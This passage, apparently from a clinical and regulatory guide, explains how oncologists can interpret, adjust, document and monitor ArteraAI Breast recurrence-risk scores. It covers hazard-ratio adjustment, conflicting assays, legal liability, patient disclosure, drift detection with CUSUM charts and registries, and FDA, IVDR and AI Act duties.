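With a reported risk of 16.6% and a hazard ratio of 1.5, the new risk is 1 − 0.834^1.5, or about 24%. Multiplying 16.6% by 1.5 gives nearly the same answer, but at higher risks this shortcut is inaccurate. For a patient at 50%, it gives 75% instead of 65%. Applying the ratio to both ends of the confidence interval gives a range of 19% to 30%, which assumes that the ratio of 1.5 is exactly right.

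The 24% is also slightly too high in most real cases, because the reported 16.6% is an average over patients with and without the new factor, and the calculation treats it as the risk for patients without it. If one in five patients in the High category had the factor, the average hazard would be 1.1 times that of patients without it. The correct ratio would then be 1.5/1.1, or 1.36, and the new risk would be about 22%. Knowing that a patient lacks the factor would lower the risk to 15%.

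Doctors rarely have the hazard ratio they need, which has to come from a study that included both the AI score and the new factor. A ratio from a study without the score is usually too large. Researchers who include both tend to emphasise instead how much the score adds to the other factors, as Mamounas and colleagues did for MI Clarity. The FDA's summary for ArteraAI Breast includes no analysis of this kind.

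Treatment is the main exception, because randomised trials measure its effect directly. If endocrine therapy cuts the hazard of metastasis by 40%, declining it multiplies the hazard by about 1.67, which would raise a woman's reported risk of 16.6% to about 26%.

When no suitable ratio exists, a doctor can still work out whether having one could change the decision. Suppose a factor doubles the hazard in studies that don't account for the score. Its effect given the score is probably somewhere between none and a doubling, which puts the patient's risk between 17% and 30%. If she would want chemotherapy at any risk above 10%, she would want it throughout that range. If her threshold is 25%, nobody knows whether her risk is above it.

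### When the score and a genomic assay disagree

Tests of the same tumour often give different results, even without AI. In 2016 John Bartlett and colleagues compared five tests on 302 patients from the pilot phase of the OPTIMA trial. All five agreed on whether the patient was at high risk in only 39% of cases.

For a 61-year-old woman with no affected nodes, a 21-gene score of 18 and a High result from ArteraAI Breast, the combined risk is known, which is unusual. In the figures that Nancy Lin described, patients with intermediate 21-gene scores and high Artera scores had a ten-year risk of 11.4%. This is a better estimate for her than either test's usual figure, and certainly better than an average of the two.

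The AI score is useful here as an estimate of her risk. It could justify more effort to help her stay on endocrine therapy, or a discussion about extending it beyond five years, but it should not determine whether she has chemotherapy. If chemotherapy cut her risk by 30%, the absolute reduction would be 3.4 percentage points, but TAILORx found almost no average benefit in women over 50 with her 21-gene score. Her real benefit could be between zero and about 3 points. The case for chemotherapy would be stronger if she were 42, given the trial's results in younger women.

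If a patient has a Low AI score but a 21-gene score of 30, the 21-gene assay should take priority, because no trial has tested leaving out chemotherapy on the basis of an AI score. A doctor might still give the AI score some weight if the patient is already reluctant to have chemotherapy, for example because of heart disease, as long as the patient knows how limited the evidence is.

These tests often disagree, so a third one, such as Prosigna or MammaPrint, could easily leave the patient no surer which result to believe. It is worth ordering only if she and her doctor agree beforehand what they would do after each possible result. Checking the existing results costs less and could explain the disagreement, since the two laboratories may have used different pieces of the tumour.

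### A score at the cut-off

A patient who scores 31 on ArteraAI Breast is one point above the cut-off. A different laboratory or scanner could easily have produced a score of 29, which is a Low result.

The difference in her actual risk is probably small. On the earlier straight-line estimate, risk rises from about 4.7% at a score of 29 to 7.4% at 33, and that range of scores covers most of the variation from rescanning. If chemotherapy cuts the risk by 30%, her expected benefit is between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points.

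- If she wants a benefit of at least 3 points, she should decline chemotherapy on either side of the cut-off.
- If she would accept it for 1 point, she should have it on either side.
- If her threshold is between 1.4 and 2.2 points, the score can't settle the decision.

In the first two cases, the doctor can set the category aside and still use the score. Another test is likely to help only in the third. Rescanning the slide in the same laboratory is a poor choice, because the laboratories in Artera's precision study often repeated their own errors. A section from another part of the tumour would be more informative, and a genomic assay would be even more so, because it is supported by trial evidence on chemotherapy.

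### A frail patient

An 83-year-old woman with heart failure has a High score and a reported risk of 16.6%. The FDA's summary mentions no correction for deaths from other causes, so this figure is closer to the risk she would have if she could not die of something else first.

The table estimates her actual chance of distant metastasis, assuming that chemotherapy cuts the hazard by 30% and that the yearly risks of metastasis and of death from other causes stay constant.

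| Chance of dying of another cause within ten years | Metastasis without chemotherapy | Metastasis with chemotherapy | Benefit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 11.9% | 4.7 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 10.7% | 4.2 |
| 60% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 3.1 |
| 80% | 8.4% | 6.0% | 2.4 |

Even with a 60% chance of dying of something else, she keeps about two-thirds of the benefit. Her higher risk of serious harm from chemotherapy is a stronger argument against it. Preventing a metastasis in year eight would also do little for someone who would have died in year nine. If she is unlikely to live ten years, the five-year risk (8.7% for the High category) is more relevant.

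The 30% reduction is also doubtful at her age. In the ASTER 70s trial, Étienne Brain and colleagues randomly assigned 1,089 women aged 70 or over with high genomic grade to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy. Adding chemotherapy did not significantly improve survival (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.03). A modest benefit is possible, but these women were fit enough to join a chemotherapy trial, and this patient might not be.

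A Low score would be a good reason to leave out chemotherapy, because the expected benefit would be below 1 point even before allowing for her health, but a High score alone is not enough to justify giving it. The most useful extra test is a geriatric assessment, which covers daily functioning, other illnesses, memory and nutrition. ASCO recommends one for patients aged 65 or over who are having chemotherapy. If it shows that she could not tolerate chemotherapy and she already takes endocrine therapy, the score may not change her treatment.

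### How strong the default should be

Doctors could treat the score as the default and depart from it only for specific reasons, or treat it as one opinion among several.

The best argument for a strong default of following the score is that people who override formulas often make worse predictions. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied US judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation on releasing defendants before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found that managers who more often overrode a job test hired people who left sooner. Neither study concerns medicine, but oncologists get slower feedback than judges, so they have less chance to learn which of their overrides work.

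The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that it lacked, which supports giving clinicians some discretion. In Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. An oncology equivalent might be a patient who takes immune-suppressing drugs after an organ transplant, since the validation study probably included hardly anyone like her. Meehl worried that clinicians find such exceptions too often.

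Patients' values are another reason for discretion. A violinist might accept that her risk is 16.6% and still refuse chemotherapy because nerve damage in her fingers would end her career. People on both sides of this argument can accept her decision, and can also agree to discard a score calculated from the wrong tumour size.

They disagree about whether a doctor may change the percentage itself because of an impression, such as a sense that a tumour is behaving aggressively, when no study has measured how well that impression predicts recurrence. Those who would allow it can point out that nobody has confirmed ArteraAI Breast's percentages in a second group of patients. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't support the doctor's number. If nobody knows whether the score is too high or too low, poor calibration is a reason to widen the range around 16.6% in both directions.

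It seems right for doctors to use the score's risk estimate by default when a patient fits the score's intended use, and to depart from it only when an input is wrong or they can name information that the score lacks. This default should be stronger for scores with good calibration studies. It applies only to the risk estimate, and the patient and doctor still decide on treatment.

### Formal duties of oversight

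When the FDA created the device type, it named incorrect interpretation by the user as one of two main risks. It relies on labelling and the company's own testing to control that risk. According to the label, only trained physicians should use the patient report, after the pathology laboratory has released it. The pathologist approves the report before release but doesn't check whether the percentage is right. These rules bind Artera but not the oncologist, because the FDA regulates devices and leaves medical practice to the states. A lawyer could still cite an ignored label warning in a malpractice case.

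The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, will require makers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, interpret the output, stay aware of automation bias and override the result (Article 14). Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26).

The delay that the European Commission proposed in 2025 is now law, under an amending regulation that the EU passed on 8 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the device industry lobbied for medical AI to follow only the MDR and IVDR, and that lawmakers refused. Most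 AI medical devices therefore remain high-risk under the Act.

The industry may still get much of what it wanted. The Commission can set aside requirements that duplicate device law, and its proposed reform of the MDR and IVDR would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept that proposal. The oversight duties could therefore change before any hospital has to meet them.

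### Liability for following or ignoring a score

Under US malpractice law, a doctor must give the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would give. Courts have decided few if any cases about AI advice, so lawyers mostly reason from general principles. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that liability for negligence generally falls on physicians even when AI was involved. Vendors have limited exposure, and hospitals may share the risk depending on the facts.

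On these principles, a doctor who gives guideline treatment is usually legally safe whatever the score, but one who departs from guidelines because of a score risks liability if the patient is harmed. Withholding chemotherapy from a woman with a 21-gene score of 30 because of a Low AI result is therefore the riskiest choice legally as well as medically. The law gives doctors much less reason to worry about overtreatment, because a doctor who gives chemotherapy that guidelines support is unlikely to be liable, even if the AI score was Low and the patient didn't need it.

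Proving that a missed treatment caused a recurrence would also be difficult. Suppose a score is wrongly low, a woman goes without chemotherapy and her cancer returns. If chemotherapy prevents 30% of recurrences, hers would still have had a 70% chance of happening with treatment. Many US states require a patient to show that the error more likely than not caused the harm, which she couldn't do. Others allow claims for the loss of a chance of a better outcome.

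Jurors may not follow the legal theory closely. In 2021 Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a scenario in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice less harshly than those who rejected it. When it had recommended non-standard care, participants were not similarly lenient towards doctors who rejected it. AJMC reports that radiologists can be seen as more liable if they disagree with an AI that correctly detected a bleed or a cancer.

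The radiology result may not transfer well to recurrence scores. If a scan shows a bleed, a reading that missed it was wrong, but a recurrence in a woman given a 3% risk doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. A jury could easily miss this distinction.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told Physicians Practice (2026) that AI could eventually redefine the standard of care. Guideline listings would probably speed up that change, and the ArteraAI Prostate Test already has one. Gerke's team ran focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that they had final responsibility (Medical Economics, 2025). Some thought that others should share that responsibility if a surgeon had followed the AI's instructions properly.

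In Europe, claims against doctors still depend on national law, but a revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. It covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

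### Telling the patient and keeping a record

Aldea and colleagues argue that patients must know when AI helps plan their treatment, particularly when it produces scores that predict outcomes. They base this on Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. They also cite the German Medical Association's ethics committee, which wants explicit consent when AI replaces a physician's judgement, unless a clinician checks that the result is plausible. A plausibility check is a weak safeguard for a recurrence score, because a wrong percentage can easily look plausible.

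A cancer-recurrence score may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, even when a doctor is involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to a cancer score, but it could matter where doctors follow scores almost automatically.

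US doctors don't usually need separate consent to run another test on tissue they have already removed, but disclosure rules are starting to appear. Since January 2026, Texas has required providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. The surgeons in Gerke's focus groups also favoured telling patients, especially when following or rejecting the AI's advice could change the outcome.

The explanation can be short. For a woman in the High category, a doctor might say, "A computer program analysed your tumour slide, along with your age, tumour size and lymph nodes. Of 100 women with results like yours, about 17 had the cancer spread within ten years, and the true number could be anywhere from 13 to 22. Chemotherapy might prevent about five of those 17 cases." The doctor should then make a recommendation and explain any departure from the score, because the patient is the person least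 equipped to reconcile two conflicting numbers.

The medical record should contain enough for another doctor to reconstruct the decision:

- the name and version of the software, the scanner and the values entered
- the score, the risk with its interval, the endpoint and the assumed treatment
- any adjustment, with the hazard ratio and its source
- the benefit the patient wanted, the decision and the reason for any departure from the score.

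For the 61-year-old with conflicting test results, a note might read: "The ArteraAI Breast result is High and the 21-gene score is 18. The ten-year metastasis risk is about 11% on endocrine therapy. I did not adjust for size or grade. The expected benefit from chemotherapy is 0 to 3 percentage points, and the patient wants at least 5. The plan is letrozole alone."

Clinicians who override a score should record a specific reason that a later reader can check, such as "patient declined endocrine therapy, so risk raised to 26%", rather than just "clinical judgement". Hospitals shouldn't rely on the software's own logs to preserve this record, because Article 26 of the AI Act, as passed, requires them to keep logs for at least six months, and a recurrence may come ten years after the decision.

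## Monitoring after deployment

A hospital that adopts a recurrence-risk score has to wait five to ten years to learn whether the percentages it gives patients are right. In the meantime, its patients, equipment and treatments will change. **Drift** is any change of this kind that makes a model less accurate, and a locked model cannot adapt to it.

Suppose a cancer centre tests 300 patients a year with ArteraAI Breast, and its patients resemble those in Artera's validation study. The software will rate about 65% of them, or 195, as low risk. At the study's five-year rate of 0.9%, about two of them will have a distant metastasis within five years. If the true rate were twice as high, there would be three or four, but that many could easily occur by chance even at a rate of 0.9%.

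To have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the centre would need about 880 low-risk patients by the usual approximation, or about 1,000 by an exact calculation. Testing that many patients would take about five years, and following up the last of them would take another five.

If the five-year metastasis rate doubled to 1.8%, few decisions about chemotherapy would change. Even if the drugs prevent 30% of metastases, doctors would have to treat about 185 of these women to prevent one metastasis within five years. A rise to 4.5% would matter more, and a centre could detect it with about 125 low-risk patients. A single centre can therefore hope to detect a large error in its low-risk patients' scores, but not a moderate one.

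Twenty centres of this size would test 1,000 low-risk patients in about three months, which is the main argument for pooled registries. But pooling doesn't shorten the five years of follow-up, so hospitals also need warning signs that appear sooner.

### What a hospital can track at once

| Measure | What a sudden change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of images the laboratory rejects | Scanner fault or poor staining |
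| Age, tumour size and nodal status, and how often each is missing | Different patients, or new ways of recording data |
| Share of patients rated high risk | A shift in the scores or in the patients |
| Scores on a fixed reference set of slides | An effect of new equipment or software |
| Agreement with the 21-gene score in patients who have both | A fault in either test, or different patients |
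| How often doctors override the score, and why | Distrust, unsuitable patients or, near zero, unthinking acceptance |

*Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after launch, distinguishes changes in patients from "workflow-induced drift", caused by changes in how staff record data or when the data become available. Workflow-induced drift could easily affect a recurrence score. For example, surgeons now leave out lymph-node surgery in some older women with small tumours, so a laboratory may have no pathological nodal status to enter for them.

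Rescanning the reference set is the fastest way to check equipment. The laboratory keeps perhaps 30 slides with known scores, including several near the cut-off, and rescans them after any change of scanner or software. To check a new stain, it has to cut and stain fresh sections from the same tumours, because the reference slides are already stained.

Thirty slides are enough to reveal a shift as large as the one between Artera's two approved scanners. Scores on the Philips averaged 1.4 points higher than on the Leica, and in the FDA's sample-by-sample results the difference had a standard deviation of about 2 points. With 30 slides, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.4 points. If scores just below the cut-off are spread evenly, an upward shift of 1.4 points would move about 8% of all patients from Low to High.

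### A control chart for the share of high-risk results

If the laboratory never rescans its reference set, it can still detect a shift from its results, for example with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The chart adds up small excesses that would go unnoticed in any single month.

1. Set the baseline. In Artera's validation study, 34.9% of patients were high risk, so a centre that tests 25 patients a month would expect about 8.7 high-risk results.
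2. Choose a change worth detecting, such as a rise to 50%, or 12.5 results a month.
3. Choose an allowance between those two numbers, here 11.
4. Each month, add the number of high-risk results to the running total and subtract 11. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Investigate when the total reaches 5.

In this invented example, the laboratory changes its stain after the third month.

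| Month | High-risk results out of 25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 (investigate) |

With these settings, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 12 years on average. It would detect a rise to 50% in about four months and a rise to 40% in about two years. A scanner shift of 1.4 points would raise the share to about 43%, which the chart would take nearly a year to detect. The reference set could reveal the shift in a day. A second chart, with the signs reversed, can detect a fall in the share.

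An alarm can occur even when the score is correct. If the centre has started treating more women with large tumours, more of its patients should be high risk. The investigator should therefore check the patients' tumour sizes and nodal status before concluding that the scanner is the cause.

### Outcomes, registries and subgroups

These early checks cannot show whether a stated risk of 16.6% is right, so a registry has to group patients by the year of their test and compare observed with expected metastases when each group reaches five and then ten years of follow-up.

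If twenty centres together tested 6,000 patients a year, about 216 of one year's patients would develop metastases within five years, at the validation study's average rate of 3.6%. That is enough to estimate the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) to within about 14%. A subgroup that made up 11% of the patients, as African American patients did in Artera's study, would have about 24 metastases. Its O/E would be uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, so the registry would have to combine several years of patients.

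National cancer registries already collect much of the necessary data, though often not recurrence. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) used English registry data and could study only deaths, because the registry had no information on recurrence. Of 372,110 cases, only 44% had complete data. A registry for recurrence scores would have to record metastases, treatment, the score and the software version from the start.

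### How treatment distorts the results

When doctors act on a risk score, they change the outcomes used to check it. Suppose high-risk patients have a 16% risk of metastasis without chemotherapy and 11.2% with it. Before the hospital adopts the score, 20% of these patients have chemotherapy, so their average risk is about 15%, which is the risk stated with the score. Afterwards, 80% have chemotherapy and the observed rate falls to about 12%. The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) is now 0.81, although nothing is wrong with the score. If the company lowered the stated risk to 12%, some patients might decline a treatment that would have helped them.

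The same effect can hide an error in the score. If the underlying risk without chemotherapy had risen from 16% to 20%, the extra treatment would have brought the observed rate back to about 15%. O/E would be close to 1, but the score would understate the risk for anyone who declined chemotherapy.

The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, but most of them have low predicted risks, and the few high-risk ones may be unusual. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, warn that ignoring this problem can produce too many false alarms. They show that monitoring untreated patients can still work if treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same underlying risk, or if any difference in that risk stays constant over time.

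Feng and colleagues' method is a CUSUM chart with an alarm limit that changes over time. They also used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay detection of a fault. This delay is a particular concern if doctors treat nearly every high-risk patient, because few untreated ones remain for comparison. They illustrated the method with a calculator for nausea after surgery. Nausea appears within days, so ten-year cancer recurrence would be a much harder test.

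Another option is to adjust the expected rate for the treatment patients received. In the example above, the expected rate would become 12%, and O/E would return to 1. This assumes that chemotherapy reduces risk by 30% in these patients, as in trials, and that the hospital's treatment records are accurate.

A hospital could also withhold the score from a random sample of patients and calculate it later. This method needs the fewest assumptions, although doctors who have learned from other patients' scores may treat these patients differently too. It needs ethical approval, which should be easier to get while nobody has shown that using the score improves outcomes.

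Chemotherapy distorts the results least in the low-risk group. Only 96 of the 827 low-risk patients in Artera's study are known to have had it. If doctors stopped giving it to such patients, the group's average risk would rise by about 4% in relative terms. An unexpectedly high recurrence rate in this group is therefore fairly good evidence of a problem with the score or with patients' endocrine therapy.

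### Clinical models that lost accuracy

PREDICT, a free online calculator based on clinical facts, is the closest precedent. Clinicians have used it since 2011 to estimate breast cancer survival and the benefit of treatment. Version 2.2 was based on patients diagnosed between 1999 and 2003 and was still in use when Grootes and colleagues updated the calculator. They tested that version on 87,182 more recent patients with oestrogen receptor-positive cancer.

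| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted breast cancer deaths within five years | 3,527 | 2,262 |
| Observed deaths | 2,228 | 2,228 |
| AUC | 0.857 | 0.861 |

Version 2.2 of the model predicted 58% too many deaths, yet ranked patients by risk almost as well as version 3.0, which replaced it. In another region, version 2.2 classified 10,053 patients as moderate or high risk, which would have made them candidates for chemotherapy. Version 3.0 reclassified 38% of them as low risk.

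Grootes and colleagues also estimated that, after adjustment for tumour features and treatment, the hazard of breast cancer death in oestrogen receptor-positive disease fell by nearly 5% with each later year of diagnosis. At that rate, a model based on patients diagnosed ten years earlier would predict roughly 60% too many deaths. Recurrence may have fallen more slowly, because some of the improvement probably came from better treatment after relapse. Even so, a recurrence score validated on patients diagnosed from 2006 onwards could easily overestimate current patients' risk.

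An updated model can still be inaccurate for some age groups, and an average over all ages could hide the errors. Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, used a Swedish register that covers more than 99% of patients. At ten years, the average error in predicted breast cancer mortality was 9.7 percentage points for version 2.2 and 4.8 for version 3.0. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* found that this later version was too optimistic for older Dutch women, increasingly so with age and each additional illness.

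Models that use routine hospital data can lose accuracy much faster. Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, studied an algorithm that prompts oncologists to discuss end-of-life care with patients at high risk of dying within 180 days. The share of deaths it missed rose from 41.0% before the pandemic to 57.5% in the second half of 2020. Overall mortality was similar, but more patients had no recent blood tests. The algorithm gave these patients an average risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for the others.

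The published version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports that calibration and overall discrimination did not markedly decline. A hospital that monitored only those measures could have missed the problem, but counting missing blood tests would have given early warning.

In the US Veterans Health Administration, a risk score flags the tenth of patients most likely to be admitted to hospital or die within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, found that the share of flagged patients who were admitted or died in that time fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over four years, adding about 18,000 false alarms. However, admissions and deaths among all patients also fell by about a fifth, which probably explains most of the decline. Nineteen inputs had shifted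 noticeably, but retraining the model without them didn't reduce the drift, so monitoring inputs can reveal a change without showing how to fix it.

### Changing a cleared tool

A company normally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a **predetermined change control plan**, the company describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

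Both Artera tools have such a plan for new scanners. For the breast tool, Artera must validate each new scanner the same way it validated the Philips scanner and confirm that the update doesn't affect scanners already in use. It then adds the scanner to the upload page, has the software check each image's metadata, adapts the image converter if necessary, and updates the label. The FDA's order for the prostate tool requires a new submission for any departure from the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

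This is a reasonable way to handle routine changes, but the FDA's summary gives no numerical limit for how far scores on a new scanner may differ from those on an old one. The FDA cleared the first two scanners despite the average difference of 1.4 points. Hospitals should therefore run their own reference slides even when a new scanner is on the approved list. The plan also doesn't cover retraining, so a company that finds drift and wants to retrain its model would probably need a new submission.

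### Reporting duties and current FDA work

US rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, as well as malfunctions that could cause them if repeated. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but individual doctors don't. These rules suit identifiable faults, such as a risk score based on another patient's slide, but are nearly useless for detecting poor calibration, because no single recurrence can reveal it.

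ECRI (2026), a non-profit patient safety organisation, expanded its reporting network in August to capture errors involving AI and called for more data on them. Voluntary reports may reveal faults that staff notice, but they are a weak way to detect poor calibration.

The FDA has begun to look for better ways to monitor AI devices after deployment. In September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure their performance in use, including what should trigger a reassessment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real World Performance of AI Enabled Medical* (2025). The request created no new duties. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper that covers monitoring after launch, but only for generative AI, a category that excludes these scores. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists AI among the agency's guidance priorities for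 fiscal 2027.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that the organisation is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework. Recurrence scores would be hard for any such framework to monitor because a recurrence can take years to appear, while the results of most other AI devices can be checked within days or months.

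### Duties in the European Union

Formal duties are broader in Europe. Under the IVDR, the maker of a slide-based score must have a plan for monitoring it after launch and must report serious incidents, which can include harm from a medical decision based on a wrong result. If the score is in class C, as seems likely, the maker must also update a safety report at least once a year.

The IVDR also requires manufacturers to report a significant increase in expected erroneous results compared with the device's stated performance. This "trend reporting" is better suited to catching poor calibration than reports about single patients, because it covers groups of patients. But someone must collect the outcomes, and the regulation doesn't require hospitals to send them to the manufacturer.

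The AI Act's high-risk rules, due to apply from August 2028, will also require makers to analyse performance throughout a system's life. Hospitals will have to monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the maker and the authorities.

### A plan for one hospital

A hospital can start with a silent trial, in which the software scores patients but doctors don't see the results. Aldea and colleagues describe a silent trial of EAGLE, an AI tool that predicts a lung cancer mutation from slides. Patients still had full genetic sequencing during the trial. Physician's Weekly reports a larger trial, in which a cancer mortality algorithm scored 24,582 patients and researchers could check its predictions after 180 days. A silent trial of a recurrence score can only test the workflow and set baselines for rejected images, missing data and the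 share of high-risk results.

In six months, the example centre would see 150 patients, enough to estimate the share of high-risk results to within about 8 percentage points. If the company allows it, the hospital should also run the software on stored slides from past patients. A centre with slides from 3,000 people diagnosed at least five years ago might have about 108 metastases to compare with the predictions. Those patients received older treatments, but the hospital would have local outcome data before launch.

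The hospital should name one person, such as a senior pathologist, to review the monthly figures, with the authority to stop the software. According to Health Data Management, Marcus Schabacker, who leads ECRI, advises hospitals that buy AI devices to decide who may switch them off and how staff will notice a failure. The hospital should also agree on its thresholds before launch, when nobody has a reason to explain away a bad result. Nobody has tested the following suggestions.

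| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| CUSUM total reaches 5, or rejected images double | Investigate within a week |
| Reference scores shift by more than 1 point on average | Stop reporting from that scanner until the cause is clear |
| A report uses the wrong patient's slide | Stop all reporting, check other recent reports and notify the company |
| Pooled O/E, adjusted for treatment, is below 0.8 or above 1.25, and chance is an unlikely explanation | Warn doctors and ask the company to recalibrate |
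| High-risk patients do no worse than low-risk patients in adequate pooled data, after allowing for treatment | Withdraw the score |

If the hospital finds a fault, it should identify every patient tested since the last satisfactory check and score their slides again on working equipment. Doctors should contact anyone whose corrected risk could change a treatment decision, starting with those who can still act on it. Chemotherapy usually begins within about three months of surgery, so if a fault takes four months to detect, some patients may be too late to start it, though they may still have other options, such as a CDK4/6 inhibitor or longer endocrine therapy. Patients who have already had chemotherapy because of a falsely high score should also be told.
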